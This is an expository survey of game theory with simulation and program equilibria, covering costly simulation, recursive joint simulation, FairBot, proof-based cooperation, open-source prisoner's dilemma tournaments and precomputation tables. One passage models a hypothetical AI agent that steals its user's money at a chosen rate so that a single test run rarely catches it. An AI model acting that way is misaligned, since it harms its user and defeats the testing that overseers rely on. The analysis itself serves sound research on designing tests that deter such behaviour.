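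Chicken has the same feature. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. An agent that is sure to see the opponent's choice will swerve if the opponent doesn't, so the opponent drives straight. Whether subsidizing simulation harms the agent then depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached, because in one of the other equilibria both drivers risk a crash.

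Sometimes both players want simulation to be expensive. Suppose the agent proposes a joint business that will earn each of them 100. If the opponent accepts, it puts its share in an account with a four-letter password, which the agent can try to guess. A right guess gives the agent 200 and the opponent −10, while a wrong one sends the agent to prison, with a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation the agent doesn't try, and both players get 100. If simulation is cheap, the agent can use it to learn the password, so the opponent foresees the theft and refuses the deal.

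Kovařík and colleagues also construct a game in which the best simulation cost lies between these extremes. The agent would get an unfair deal without simulation, and the opponent would get one if the agent always simulated. Since either player can opt out, they cooperate only if the cost is above zero but low enough for simulation to be worthwhile.

### Randomness that a simulation does not reveal

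The password is at risk only because the simulation reveals the opponent's random choices. That is realistic if the opponent computes its "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value in its own code. But if the numbers come from a physical source, such as electrical noise, running the code elsewhere will give different ones. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that pays c to learn the probability of each of the opponent's moves, but not which move the opponent will make. This information is useless against an opponent that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

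Simulation is also useless in their version of the trust game, where cooperation earns Alice and Bob 20 each, a theft moves 100 from Alice to Bob, and simulation costs 2. Bob sends a robot to play for him. If the robot always cooperates, he can replace it with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, and Alice will still trust it after simulating. He can keep lowering the rate to just above 100/120, or about 83.3 percent, because trusting is still slightly better for her than walking out, and she has already spent the 2. But Alice foresees that trusting such a robot won't earn the 2 back, so she doesn't simulate. Without simulation, Bob's robot always defects, so she walks out, as before.

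Kovařík and colleagues extend this to every game in which the opponent sees the agent's move before choosing its own, provided the opponent never picks a reply when another would be better for both players. In these games, this kind of simulation adds no equilibrium that is better for both players than the original ones.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust Bob partially and the robot can't tell partial trust from full trust. Suppose partial trust earns each of them 10 if the robot cooperates and transfers only 25 from Alice to Bob if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than 75/85 of the time, or about 88.2 percent, Alice prefers partial trust to full trust, which is worse for Bob. He therefore keeps the rate at 88.2 percent, and Alice makes an average profit of about 5.9 before the cost of simulating.

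In equilibrium, Bob sends this robot 92 percent of the time and one that always defects the other 8 percent. Alice simulates about 31 percent of the time and otherwise trusts Bob partially. She gets about 3.4 and Bob gets about 17.2, whereas both would get nothing without simulation.

Kovařík and colleagues find that simulation also helps in some games where the players must agree on one of several joint ventures and then trust each other. In some games, hidden randomness makes simulation better for both players, because the opponent can let the agent study its program and still keep a randomly chosen password secret. In general, deciding whether simulation adds a better equilibrium is NP-hard here too.

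A single test run reveals even less about an agent than its action probabilities would. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) considers an AI agent that can invest a user's money, for a payoff of 1, or steal it, for a payoff of 3. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation and withholds the money if it steals. The agent can't tell which run is real, so it must steal with the same probability p in both. Its average payoff is (1 − p)(1 + 2p), which is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/8, slightly more than the 1 it would get by always investing. A second independent test would change the average payoff to (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), which is highest at p = 0, so two tests are enough to make stealing unprofitable.

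### Recursive joint simulation

So far only one player has been able to simulate. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a device that shows both players a simulation of the game they are about to play. In the prisoner's dilemma, players still defect after seeing one such simulation, because they know that they are in the real game and that no one will react to their moves.

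The recursive version gives the simulated players the same device. Before anyone moves, the device runs a simulation with probability p. Inside that simulation it may run another, and so on until it doesn't run the next one. The players at the deepest level move first. Those one level up see these moves and then make their own, and this continues up to the real players. Only the real players' moves determine the payoffs. No player can tell whether there is another level above.

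With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator), suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection at a lower level. A player about to move has a probability of 1 − p of being real. If it is real, defecting gains it 2, from 3 to 5. If it is in a simulation, every level above will see the defection and defect too, so its real counterpart gets 1 instead of 3. Cooperating is therefore better if p is above one half. With p just above one half, the players choose about twice on average, counting the real game, so cooperation need not take much computation. If the device declines only 1 percent of the time, they choose a hundred times on average.

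Kovarik and colleagues prove that the recursive game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with probability p of another round each time. The folk theorem, a standard result for repeated games, therefore applies. If p is high enough, any outcome that the game's payoffs allow can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. Some of these outcomes are unfair, such as one where a player must accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues reply that players would have to agree to use the device, and would agree only if they expected to gain.

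A known limit on the number of simulations prevents cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the device can run at most three, players who have seen three know that they are real, so they defect. Players who have seen two are either real or know that the players at the next level will defect whatever they do, so they defect too. The same reasoning applies at every level down to the deepest. Some games with several equilibria allow cooperation even with a fixed limit. In others, cooperation requires the players to be uncertain about how many simulations the device can run.

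The players must also be unable to detect a simulation, which is easier to ensure for some programs than for others. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of two donors, Alice and Bob, who will each give more to a charity if the other does. Each sends a trusted third party, Cecile, a program that takes a list of simulated donations and returns an amount of up to $100,000. Because their only input is numbers, the programs can't distinguish a simulation from the run that counts. If the programs instead had to log in to their owners' bank accounts to send the money, Cecile would have to build indistinguishable copies of the banks' systems.

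## Programs that simulate each other

Recursive joint simulation needs an outside device that runs the game and decides how deep the nesting goes. Without one, two programs that want to forecast each other have to run each other's code. A natural program for the prisoner's dilemma copies whatever its opponent does:

```
def Copycat(opponent):
    return opponent(Copycat)
```

The call `opponent(Copycat)` runs the opponent's code with Copycat's own code as input. If the opponent decides without simulating another program, Copycat soon gets an answer. A player who knows they face Copycat does best to submit a program that cooperates, since that earns 3 and defecting earns 1. But if both players submit Copycat, each program runs a copy of the other, which runs a copy of the first, and so on. Each copy waits for the one it runs, so none returns an answer.

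A larger budget only makes the chain longer, and often not by much. If each program takes ten steps to interpret one step of the next, one step at the second level takes 100 of the agent's steps, and a budget of a million steps covers a single step at the sixth level. Programs can avoid this overhead by calling each other directly as functions, but the chain still has no end.

### Comparing source code

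Game theorists call this setting a program game. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other programs' source code and returns an action, and the actions determine the payoffs. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one per player, where no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma compares its source code with the opponent's as text, without running the opponent. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1, because it defects. The comparison takes a few steps per character, and every program halts because Tennenholtz's programming language has no loops. According to AXRP, researchers had already found much the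 same program in the 1980s.

A player's threat point is the most it can get when all the others try to keep its payoff down. Tennenholtz proves that in every game, program equilibria can produce any payoffs that give each player at least its threat point, as long as the players could reach those payoffs by choosing their strategies independently. To achieve such payoffs, everyone submits the same program, which contains the agreed strategies and a punishment for each player. If one player's program text differs, the other programs carry out the punishment for that player.

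The agreed strategies can be very unequal. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player might cooperate 60 percent of the time while the other always cooperates. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets 3.8 and the second gets 1.8. The second player accepts this because 1.8 is above its threat point of 1, and it would still accept if the first player cooperated only a third of the time.

These equilibria are fragile because the programs' texts have to match exactly. Two such programs defect against each other if one contains an extra space, or if one says "if the texts match, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other says "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but players who write their programs separately would hardly ever produce the same one.

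### A step limit on both sides

A program can also end the regress by simulating its opponent under a step limit and using a default forecast if the simulation doesn't finish. Suppose the agent has a budget of a million steps, enough to simulate 90,000 of the opponent's. The opponent works the same way, but its budget of 20 million steps lets it simulate 1,990,000 of the agent's. The agent reaches its limit while the nested copies are still calling each other, so it acts on its default forecast. This takes the agent less than a million steps, so the opponent, which has the larger limit, can simulate the agent to the end and predict what it will do.

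Because simulation adds overhead, the opponent needs a little over ten times the agent's time budget to finish simulating the agent. If the budgets are closer than that, both simulations can run out of time, and both programs then act on their defaults.

Neither default is safe in the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent copies its forecast and the default forecast is C, it cooperates with other copiers, which predict this and cooperate too. But any program that wastes 90,000 steps and then defects gets 5. If the default is D, wasting steps gains nothing, but the agent defects against every copier with a similar or larger budget, and both get 1. An unfinished run looks the same whether the opponent is a copier or a program that wastes steps and then defects, so the agent would have to use the opponent's source code to tell them apart.

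A program with a much larger budget can also stop copying and defect once it predicts that the agent will cooperate. In Chicken, by contrast, the program being predicted has the advantage if its default is to drive straight.

### Cooperating outright with a small probability

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, changes Copycat by one line:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if random() < eps:
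        return "C"
    return opponent(FairBot)
```

The program that Oesterheld calls the ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, they call each other until one of the copies cooperates outright. The copy that called it then cooperates too, and so does every copy up to the top. Both players are therefore certain to cooperate for any positive ε.

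Let M be the mean number of runs in the chain, counting the outermost one. The outermost run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same kind. So M = 1 + (1 − ε)M, which gives M = 1/ε. If ε is one tenth, the chain has ten runs on average, nine of them simulations. The chain ends even if only one of the programs has the extra line. Against plain Copycat, the mean is 2/ε − 1, because only every other run can end the chain.

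A larger ε shortens the chain but makes FairBot cooperate more often with an opponent that always defects. FairBot cooperates with such an opponent with probability ε and defects otherwise, so the opponent gets 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε on average. Cooperating would give it 3, so it gains nothing by always defecting if ε is at most 1/2.

An opponent that defects only some of the time is harder to deter. Say it defects with probability q, using fresh random numbers in every run. FairBot defects with probability (1 − ε)q, independently of what the opponent does in the real game. Averaging over the four outcomes, the opponent gets

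3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q².

For small q the last term is negligible, so an opponent gains by defecting a little whenever 3ε − 1 is positive. To deter every opponent, ε must be at most 1/3.

| ε | Mean runs | Payoff for always defecting | Best payoff by randomising | FairBot's payoff against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 3 (never defects) | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.8 | 3 (never defects) | 0.8 |
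| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 3 (never defects) | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.02 (defects 1 time in 6) | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.125 (defects 1 time in 2) | 0.5 |

The two limits differ because punishment lowers a defector's payoff more than a cooperator's. When FairBot defects, an opponent that is also defecting in the real game gets 1 instead of 5, a loss of 4, while one that is cooperating gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. A program that rarely defects is usually cooperating when it is punished, so it usually loses only 3.

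*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. A punishment then reduces the opponent's payoff by 3 whether the opponent cooperates or defects, and the only condition is that ε is at most 2/3.

Oesterheld compares FairBot to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. FairBot's outright cooperation corresponds to the first round, and the move it simulates corresponds to the opponent's previous move. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, tit for tat deters constant defection if the chance of another round is at least 1/2, and all other deviations if it is at least 2/3. These thresholds match the two limits on ε, since 1 − ε is the chance of another run. Oesterheld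 turns other strategies that react only to the opponent's last move into programs in the same way, and shows that each program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy it comes from.

An average of three runs is enough for full deterrence at these payoffs. A smaller ε only reduces what the agent loses to programs that defect anyway. Lowering ε from 1/3 to 0.01 saves a third of a point against a constant defector but adds 97 runs on average against a copy. The post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* identifies long running times as one of FairBot's problems. In the AXRP interview, Filan also called the repeated back-and-forth wasteful, and Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could shorten it. If the compiler detected that both programs only pass an answer up the chain, it could draw the chain's length at random and skip the runs. For two FairBots, it could return C immediately.

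FairBot still has no protection against an opponent designed to run forever, but it can be given a step limit after which it defects. If ε is 1/3 and the limit allows twenty runs, two FairBots would reach it in only about 3 of 10,000 matches. Defecting at the limit therefore does little harm here, whereas it always made two plain copiers defect against each other.

FairBot reacts only to what the opponent does, so spaces and variable names in the opponent's code make no difference. But it cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which gives it a payoff of 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Filan thought this a serious flaw, since most things an agent meets don't respond to its behaviour. Oesterheld agreed that no one should cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, but was less sure about a program that a strategic player has submitted.

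Such a player might choose a program at random from a list. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. An agent that exploits the first program therefore loses the cooperation of the second. It also can't tell whether it is in the real game or in a simulation that the second program is running to test it.

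### Three or more players

In a game with n players, an agent that wants to predict all the others has to simulate n − 1 programs. If each of those programs does the same with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise cooperates without simulating anyone, every call produces (n − 1)(1 − ε) further calls on average. The calls are certain to end if this number is at most one, though their mean total is finite only if it is below one. Above one, there is a positive probability that they never stop. To guarantee that the calls end, ε must therefore be at least (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is 1/2 for three players, 2/3 for four and 0.9 for eleven. With eleven players, each program would then cooperate at least nine times in ten regardless of what the others do, which does very little to deter defection.

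With three players, let x be the probability that a call finishes. A call finishes if it cooperates outright or if both of the calls it makes finish, so x = ε + (1 − ε)x². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and the smaller one is correct. When ε is 0.1, only one call in nine finishes.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that one simulation is sometimes enough. In their three-player prisoner's dilemma, a player can give 1 to everyone, itself included, or keep 2 for itself. Each program picks one of the other players at random, simulates it and copies what it does. This deters defection if ε is at most 1/3, because everyone stops cooperating no matter who defected first, which punishes the defector along with the rest.

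In the next game, the programs must identify which player defected first. Players 2 and 3 can each give every player 3 points or defect by taking 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only move 3 points from one of them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 3 and the simulation defects, player 3 may have defected first or may be punishing player 2 for an earlier defection. The simulation doesn't show which player to fine, and no method of simulating one player at a time solves this problem.

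Cooper and colleagues propose that each program decide how deep its simulations will go before it starts them. Suppose all programs can read the same sequence of random numbers, which begins 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, and that ε is 0.3. The first number below ε comes after three others, so a program reading the sequence is at time step 3. It simulates every program, including itself, on the same sequence with the first one, two or three numbers removed. These simulated programs are at time steps 2, 1 and 0. A program at time step 0 acts at once, so the nesting is never more than three levels deep. The original program then has a record of what every program did at each earlier time step, as in a repeated game, and can see which defected first. None of the simulated programs can tell whether there are later time steps.

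The number of calls still grows quickly if each program runs everything from scratch. With three players, a program at time step 10 sets off 4¹⁰ calls in total, or about a million. But only 30 of the simulations are distinct, one for each player at each of the ten earlier time steps. If the programs store and reuse each result, the mean running time is polynomial in 1/ε. Without storage, the mean is infinite for small ε, even though every run ends.

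Cooper and colleagues show that programs with shared random numbers can reach every outcome that text comparison allows, and more. Any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than its threat point. The programs can also detect when a simulated program has used random numbers of its own, and punish it.

If each program has only its own random numbers, some of these equilibria disappear. For example, suppose three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, all three pirates get 9 whatever the third one does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

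Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects whenever a certain random number is below 3/4. Every copy of pirate 1 in the simulations run by any one program gets the same number, so either all of them defect or none does. Each of the other two pirates therefore detects a defection in its simulations with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 does in the real game. They both hire a lawyer only 9 times in 16, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66, which is still more than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

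The difficulty disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's move. Then only the average amount of punishment matters, not whether punishments coincide with defections. Cooper and colleagues prove that in such games, programs with private random numbers can reach any payoffs that the players could get by randomising independently, as long as these are above the threat points. The game with the fines is an example. A player who defects gains 5 but loses 6 if the others notice, which they do with probability 1 − ε, so cooperation is stable if ε is below 1/6.

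Other ways of simulating can sometimes do better. Suppose player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who then receives $6 and can either keep it all or play fair by returning $4. Player 1 simulates player 2 and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 is fair. If player 2 is fair with probability f, it gets f(6 − 4f) on average, which is highest at f = 3/4, so it does best by cheating a quarter of the time. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, player 2's average becomes f²(6 − 4f), which is highest when it is always fair. The second test removes the incentive to cheat, as it does for the agent that might steal its user's money. Player 1 can run both tests without starting an endless chain of simulations because player 2 simulates no one.

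Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that use each other's code only by running it can sustain full cooperation among the pirates, unless the programs share random numbers or can threaten to run forever. It is still not known exactly which outcomes such programs can reach in general.

### Proving instead of running

An agent can avoid the regress by searching for a proof that the opponent cooperates. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) proposes a program that cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate without needing endless proofs about each other's proofs, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would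 make P true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and both programs cooperate without running each other. Oesterheld shows that the program also cooperates with the ε-grounded Fair Bot, because that bot copies whatever the program does against it. The original program has no limit on the length of proofs, so no one could run it. Andrew Critch proved in 2019 that cooperation survives if each program checks only proofs up to some length, and the two limits may differ as long as both are large enough. But the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, and Barasz et al. added a note in 2021 that bounded versions of their own results had yet to be proved. For an opponent such as a large neural network, there may be no proof short enough to find.

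### Tournaments with visible source code

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a one-round prisoner's dilemma tournament on LessWrong. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a language in which a program can easily run another program's source code. Every function played once against every other. In each match, a function received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). If it ran out of time or returned anything else, it got the payoff for cooperating and its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. A program therefore couldn't earn more points by crashing, or by making its opponent crash, than by an ordinary defection. The program with the highest total won half a bitcoin.

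The top three of the 21 entries scored 39, 38 and 36 points, and all of them ignored the opponent's code. The winner defected at random about 80 percent of the time, and the other two in effect tossed a coin.

Chance had a lot to do with this order. Three entries cooperated with everyone, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28, only because other programs happened to make different random choices against them. The winner was just five points ahead of the three programs tied for fourth place. A participant later ran the whole tournament another hundred times and published the averages. They look quite different for some of the entries:

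| Behaviour of the entry | Tournament score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with constant cooperators, otherwise waits nine seconds and defects | 33 | 37.1 |
| Defects against everyone | 34 | 36.2 |
| Defects at random about 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| Tosses a coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| Tosses a coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| Cooperates with everyone (three entries) | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 |

The reruns remove the luck of single matches, but the 21 programs stay the same. Many of them cooperated regardless of what they faced, which helps programs that defect. One entry cooperated with constant defectors because their code didn't contain words such as "quine" or "eval". The program that defected against everyone was meant to mirror its opponents, but a safety check always stopped it from cooperating. The scores are therefore evidence of how few entrants wrote working conditional programs,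 and only weak evidence of how well simulation would do among programs that handle it properly.

Several entries simulated the opponent alongside a timer and defected if it took too long, which is a step limit with a default of D. The entry that waited nine seconds exploited the time limit, since a program that ran it twice without a timer would use up its ten seconds and score 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. After waiting, this entry checked the clock in case an opponent had deleted the waiting instruction from the copy it was simulating. In the discussion before the contest, one participant described a program that mirrors its opponent but has a tiny chance of cooperating outright, five years before Oesterheld published the idea.

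A tournament in 2014 used matches of 100 rounds, with 3 points each per round for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. The programs could simulate each other, and all but three did. Because the number of rounds was fixed, programs could avoid simulating each other endlessly by simulating only the rounds still to come. Each nested simulation then starts closer to the end of the match, so the nesting stops by round 100.

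One participant described a simple strategy of this kind. It cooperates until someone defects, and defects from then on. In round 98, it simulates the opponent's moves in the final two rounds, and starts defecting at once if the simulation shows a defection or runs out of time. An opponent that would defect at the end then gets at most 3 points from the last three rounds instead of 9. Against a copy of itself, the strategy cooperates in all 100 rounds.

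Cooperation was far more common than in the first tournament. When the organiser matched the entries against their own copies, eight cooperated throughout. But repetition supports cooperation even without simulation, since a program can punish a defection in the next round. A version of tit for tat that used no simulation had the second-highest average score, though it didn't reach the finals. Simulation could also lead to mutual defection. VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot and TatForTitBot, which both used it, defected against each other for nearly their whole match and finished with 104 and 99 points, when cooperating throughout would have given them 300 each.

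## Preparing answers in advance

The programs in those tournaments simulated each other during the match, with a clock running. Often there is also time beforehand, when the agent's designer can run the programs it may meet and store the answers. This is precomputation, and the stored answers form a table. For deterministic opponents that ignore the agent, the procedure is short:

```
def build_table(programs, T):
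    table = {}
    for p in programs:
        finished, output = run(p, max_steps=T)
        if finished:
            table[p] = (output, best_reply(output))
        else:
            table[p] = ("unfinished", None)
    return table

def Agent(opponent):
    output, reply = table.get(opponent, ("missing", None))
    if reply is None:
        reply = best_reply(DEFAULT)
    return reply
```

The designer chooses the list of programs and the limit T, and runs `build_table` once. During the match the agent only looks up the opponent's code in the table, which takes a few steps per character. Storing the reply with the output also saves the steps the agent would otherwise reserve for choosing its move.

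Simulating during the match gave the agent 95.8 percent accuracy on the example pool. If the designer runs every program in the pool for a million steps beforehand, accuracy rises to about 98.7 percent, and the agent uses hardly any of its budget.

### The size of a complete table

That calculation assumes that the designer has a list of the pool. Without one, the safe course would be to run every program up to some length. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of at most n bits, counting the empty one, and any of them might be a program. If each run takes a million steps, and two bits are enough to record "C", "D" or "unfinished", the totals are:

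| Longest program | Number of programs | Steps to run them all | Time at a billion steps per second | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2.1 × 10^6 | 2.1 × 10^12 | 35 minutes | 0.5 megabytes |
| 40 bits | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 70 years | 550 gigabytes |
| 60 bits | 2.3 × 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 73 million years | 580 petabytes |

Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. The opponent with the trillion-pass loop is 127 characters long, or about 1,000 bits, so no complete table will ever include it.

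Even the 20-bit table makes sense only if saving a step during the match matters much more than saving one beforehand. If the agent meets a thousand different programs, the designer has run about 2,000 programs for each one the agent meets.

### Ginsberg's counting argument

Robotics researchers argued about complete tables in the 1980s. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving a robot a "universal plan", which specifies a reaction to each situation instead of one fixed course of action. The robot looks at its surroundings, finds the matching reaction and carries it out. In his example, the robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders around knocking them over.

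Two years later, Ginsberg (1989) argued in *Universal Planning* that such plans are almost always too large to store, even if working them out takes no time. Suppose the robot has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and every combination of readings can occur, giving 2^n situations. If a plan only specifies whether to act in each situation, there are 2^(2^n) possible plans. With 20 sensors, that is 2^1,048,576.

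Ginsberg then counts the circuits that could hold a plan. Circuits are built from 16 types of gate, each with two inputs and one output. In a circuit with g gates, each input can come from any of the g gates or n sensors, and so can the signal that makes the robot act. There are therefore at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g+1) such circuits. Different plans need different circuits, so g must be large enough for this number to reach 2^(2^n), the number of possible plans. Solving for g gives about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and 15 billion for 40. Ginsberg puts the growth at the order of 2^n. It is slightly slower, though still exponential, because each gate takes more bits to describe in a larger circuit. With 20 sensors, circuits of half the required size could hold fewer than one in 2^500,000 of the possible plans.

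The same argument applies to an agent that reads its opponent's code. The n bits of code take the place of the sensor readings, and the plan assigns a reply to each program. Almost none of these plans can be implemented by anything much smaller than the full table.

Ginsberg's argument is about the average plan, and the plans people want may be unusual. His own example was a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and he thought it impractical to specify an action for each. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied with Blockhead, a program that solves the fruitcake problem efficiently, and attributed the difficulty to how universal plans represent the world. A small program could handle nearly every arrangement with one rule, which is to find the next block the stack needs, clear away anything on top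 of it, and put it in place.

Ginsberg had already discussed a similar solution by Nils Nilsson. Nilsson's robot had special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Ginsberg wrote that the solution was hardly surprising, since the sensors supplied most of the answer. He also doubted that other problems would be so orderly. In chess, moving one piece by one square can change the best move. Even in the problem with the blocks and the baby, a sensible person might lock the baby in the bathroom, and whether that is a good idea depends on things like whose baby it is.

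*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans as a trade of space for time. Such a plan uses memory to store reactions to classes of situations, which shortens the average response time. An agent can likewise store answers for classes of programs. If a program uses five variables with one-letter names, there are 7,893,600 ways to name them, and all of these versions behave alike. An agent that renames variables in a standard order and deletes comments before looking up the code needs only one entry for the whole class.

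The table that `build_table` produces can always be compressed, because the short program that builds it, together with the list of programs, describes it completely. But to recover an entry from this description, the agent has to run the simulation again, which is the work the table was supposed to save. A compressed table is useful only if it is short and the agent can look up entries quickly. Renaming variables and the rule for stacking blocks both meet these conditions, but there is no reason to expect that something similar exists for programs in general.

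The two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Ginsberg accepted that an agent can plan for reasonably likely contingencies, or even vaguely likely ones, as long as it can think again when something else happens. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguishes plans that specify an action in every situation, which he objects to, from caches that hold earlier results for some situations.

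### Which programs to prepare for

A designer who can't prepare for everything has to decide what comes first. Horvitz (2001), in *Principles and applications of continual computation*, studies a computer that has idle time before its next problem and doesn't know which problem that will be or when it will arrive. Suppose an agent will next meet one of three programs:

| Program | Chance of meeting it | Steps to run it |
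|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 600,000 |
| Y | 30% | 100,000 |
| Z | 20% | 50,000 |

Without preparation, the agent will wait an average of 340,000 steps for its answer. If it has 150,000 idle steps, it could finish Y and Z, which would reduce the average wait to 300,000 steps. Or it could spend them all on X, which would reduce the average wait to 265,000 steps even though X would remain unfinished.

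Horvitz proves that the second choice minimises the expected delay. The agent should take the problems in order of probability, whatever their sizes, and finish each one before starting another. Each step spent on a problem saves one step later if that problem comes up, so the step's expected saving equals the problem's probability. The agent only needs to know the order of the probabilities, and the rule is best however much idle time there is. If delay does more harm in some cases than in others, the agent ranks the problems by probability times harm per step of delay. If Y were three times as urgent as X, Y would score 0.9 against X's 0.5 and come first.

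This rule minimises waiting, but an agent with a fixed budget has a different problem. Suppose it can simulate only 90,000 steps during the match. Z will then finish without preparation, Y needs 10,000 steps of preparation and X needs 510,000. If the agent spends all its idle time on X, it still can't finish X, so it has a certain forecast only when it meets Z, 20 percent of the time. If it spends 10,000 steps on Y, it has a certain forecast when it meets Y or Z, 50 percent of the time. Horvitz's proof requires the harm from delay to grow in proportion to its length, but here all the harm comes at the deadline. He says that in such cases the agent generally has to search for a good allocation, and the best one can depend on how much idle time there will be.

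When an anytime algorithm makes its largest gains at the start, the agent should keep switching to whichever problem currently offers the greatest expected gain per step. For example, when the agent samples the opponent that returns C 70 percent of the time, the first run makes its prediction eight percentage points more accurate than a coin toss, the next two add about 1.7 points each on average, and the eight after that add about 0.7 each. Three runs each of several likely opponents are therefore worth more than many runs of one. Switching may take time, for instance to save one run and load another. Horvitz calculates that for two problems with steady gains, switching is worthwhile only if the average idle time remaining exceeds the gain lost by switching divided by the difference between the two rates of gain.

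A similar rule can decide what to keep in memory. Horvitz values a stored result by the improvement it would bring, multiplied by the chance of needing it. Finding the most valuable collection that fits in a given space is NP-complete, so he suggests ranking results by value per unit of memory. A procedure based on this ranking gets at least half the best possible value. For the agent's table, the ranking favours finished runs, because a finished program's output takes two bits, while continuing an unfinished run later requires a copy of the program's entire memory.

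### Preparing against an opponent who also prepares

Horvitz takes the probabilities of future problems as given. Chess players can't quite do that, because a player who always opens the same way will soon meet opponents who have studied that opening. *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints* (Orton, 2021) analyses games in which both players can prepare. The players take turns, both see every move, and the game is zero-sum. A win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0.

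Each player has a fast policy and a slow policy. The fast policy, which could be Stockfish (a strong open-source chess program) with one second per move, chooses moves during the game. The slow policy, perhaps Stockfish with an hour per move, is available only before the game, when each player selects a set of positions and memorises the slow policy's move in each. During the game, the player instantly plays the memorised move if it has one for the current position, and otherwise uses the fast policy.

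A position here means the whole sequence of moves so far, so two move orders that lead to the same board count separately. If a player memorises a position, it must also memorise every earlier position in that game where it was to move. A player that leaves its memorised set therefore never returns to it. The slow policy's moves may be strong in general without being aimed at a particular opponent. The player uses its knowledge of the opponent to decide which positions to memorise.

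Each memorised position costs its owner a penalty λ. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets that the players memorise, player 1's total payoff is

u − λ₁|S₁| + λ₂|S₂|,

where u is the expected result of the game and |S| is the number of positions in S. At λ = 0.00001, memorising 10,000 positions costs 0.1, a tenth of a win. The last term keeps the game zero-sum by crediting each player with what the other spends.

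### How much memory a predictable opponent requires

A player can play memorised moves until it is clearly ahead, perhaps by a piece, and then let the fast policy finish, so it doesn't have to memorise whole games. The number of positions it must memorise depends on how many different routes the games follow.

Let v be some level of advantage, such as an expected result of 0.9. Orton considers the positions at which player 1, playing the slow policy, first has an advantage of at least v, meaning that its fast policy would average v or better from there. Let P be the probability that it ever gets that far. If it does, the game may arrive at any of many such positions, and H is the entropy of that distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. If N positions are equally likely, H is the natural logarithm of N, and if the game always arrives at the same one, H is zero. Let L be the maximum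 number of moves in a game. Orton's first theorem states that for any ε between 0 and 1, player 1 can secure an average result of at least

(1 − ε)·v·P

by memorising at most L(1 − ε)e^(H/ε) positions.

Orton ranks the positions where the advantage first appears from most to least likely. If the distribution over these positions has low entropy, a few of them must hold most of the probability, and Orton shows that the first (1 − ε)e^(H/ε) have a combined probability of at least 1 − ε. Player 1 memorises the route to each of these, with at most L positions per route, and gets at least v whenever the game follows a memorised route.

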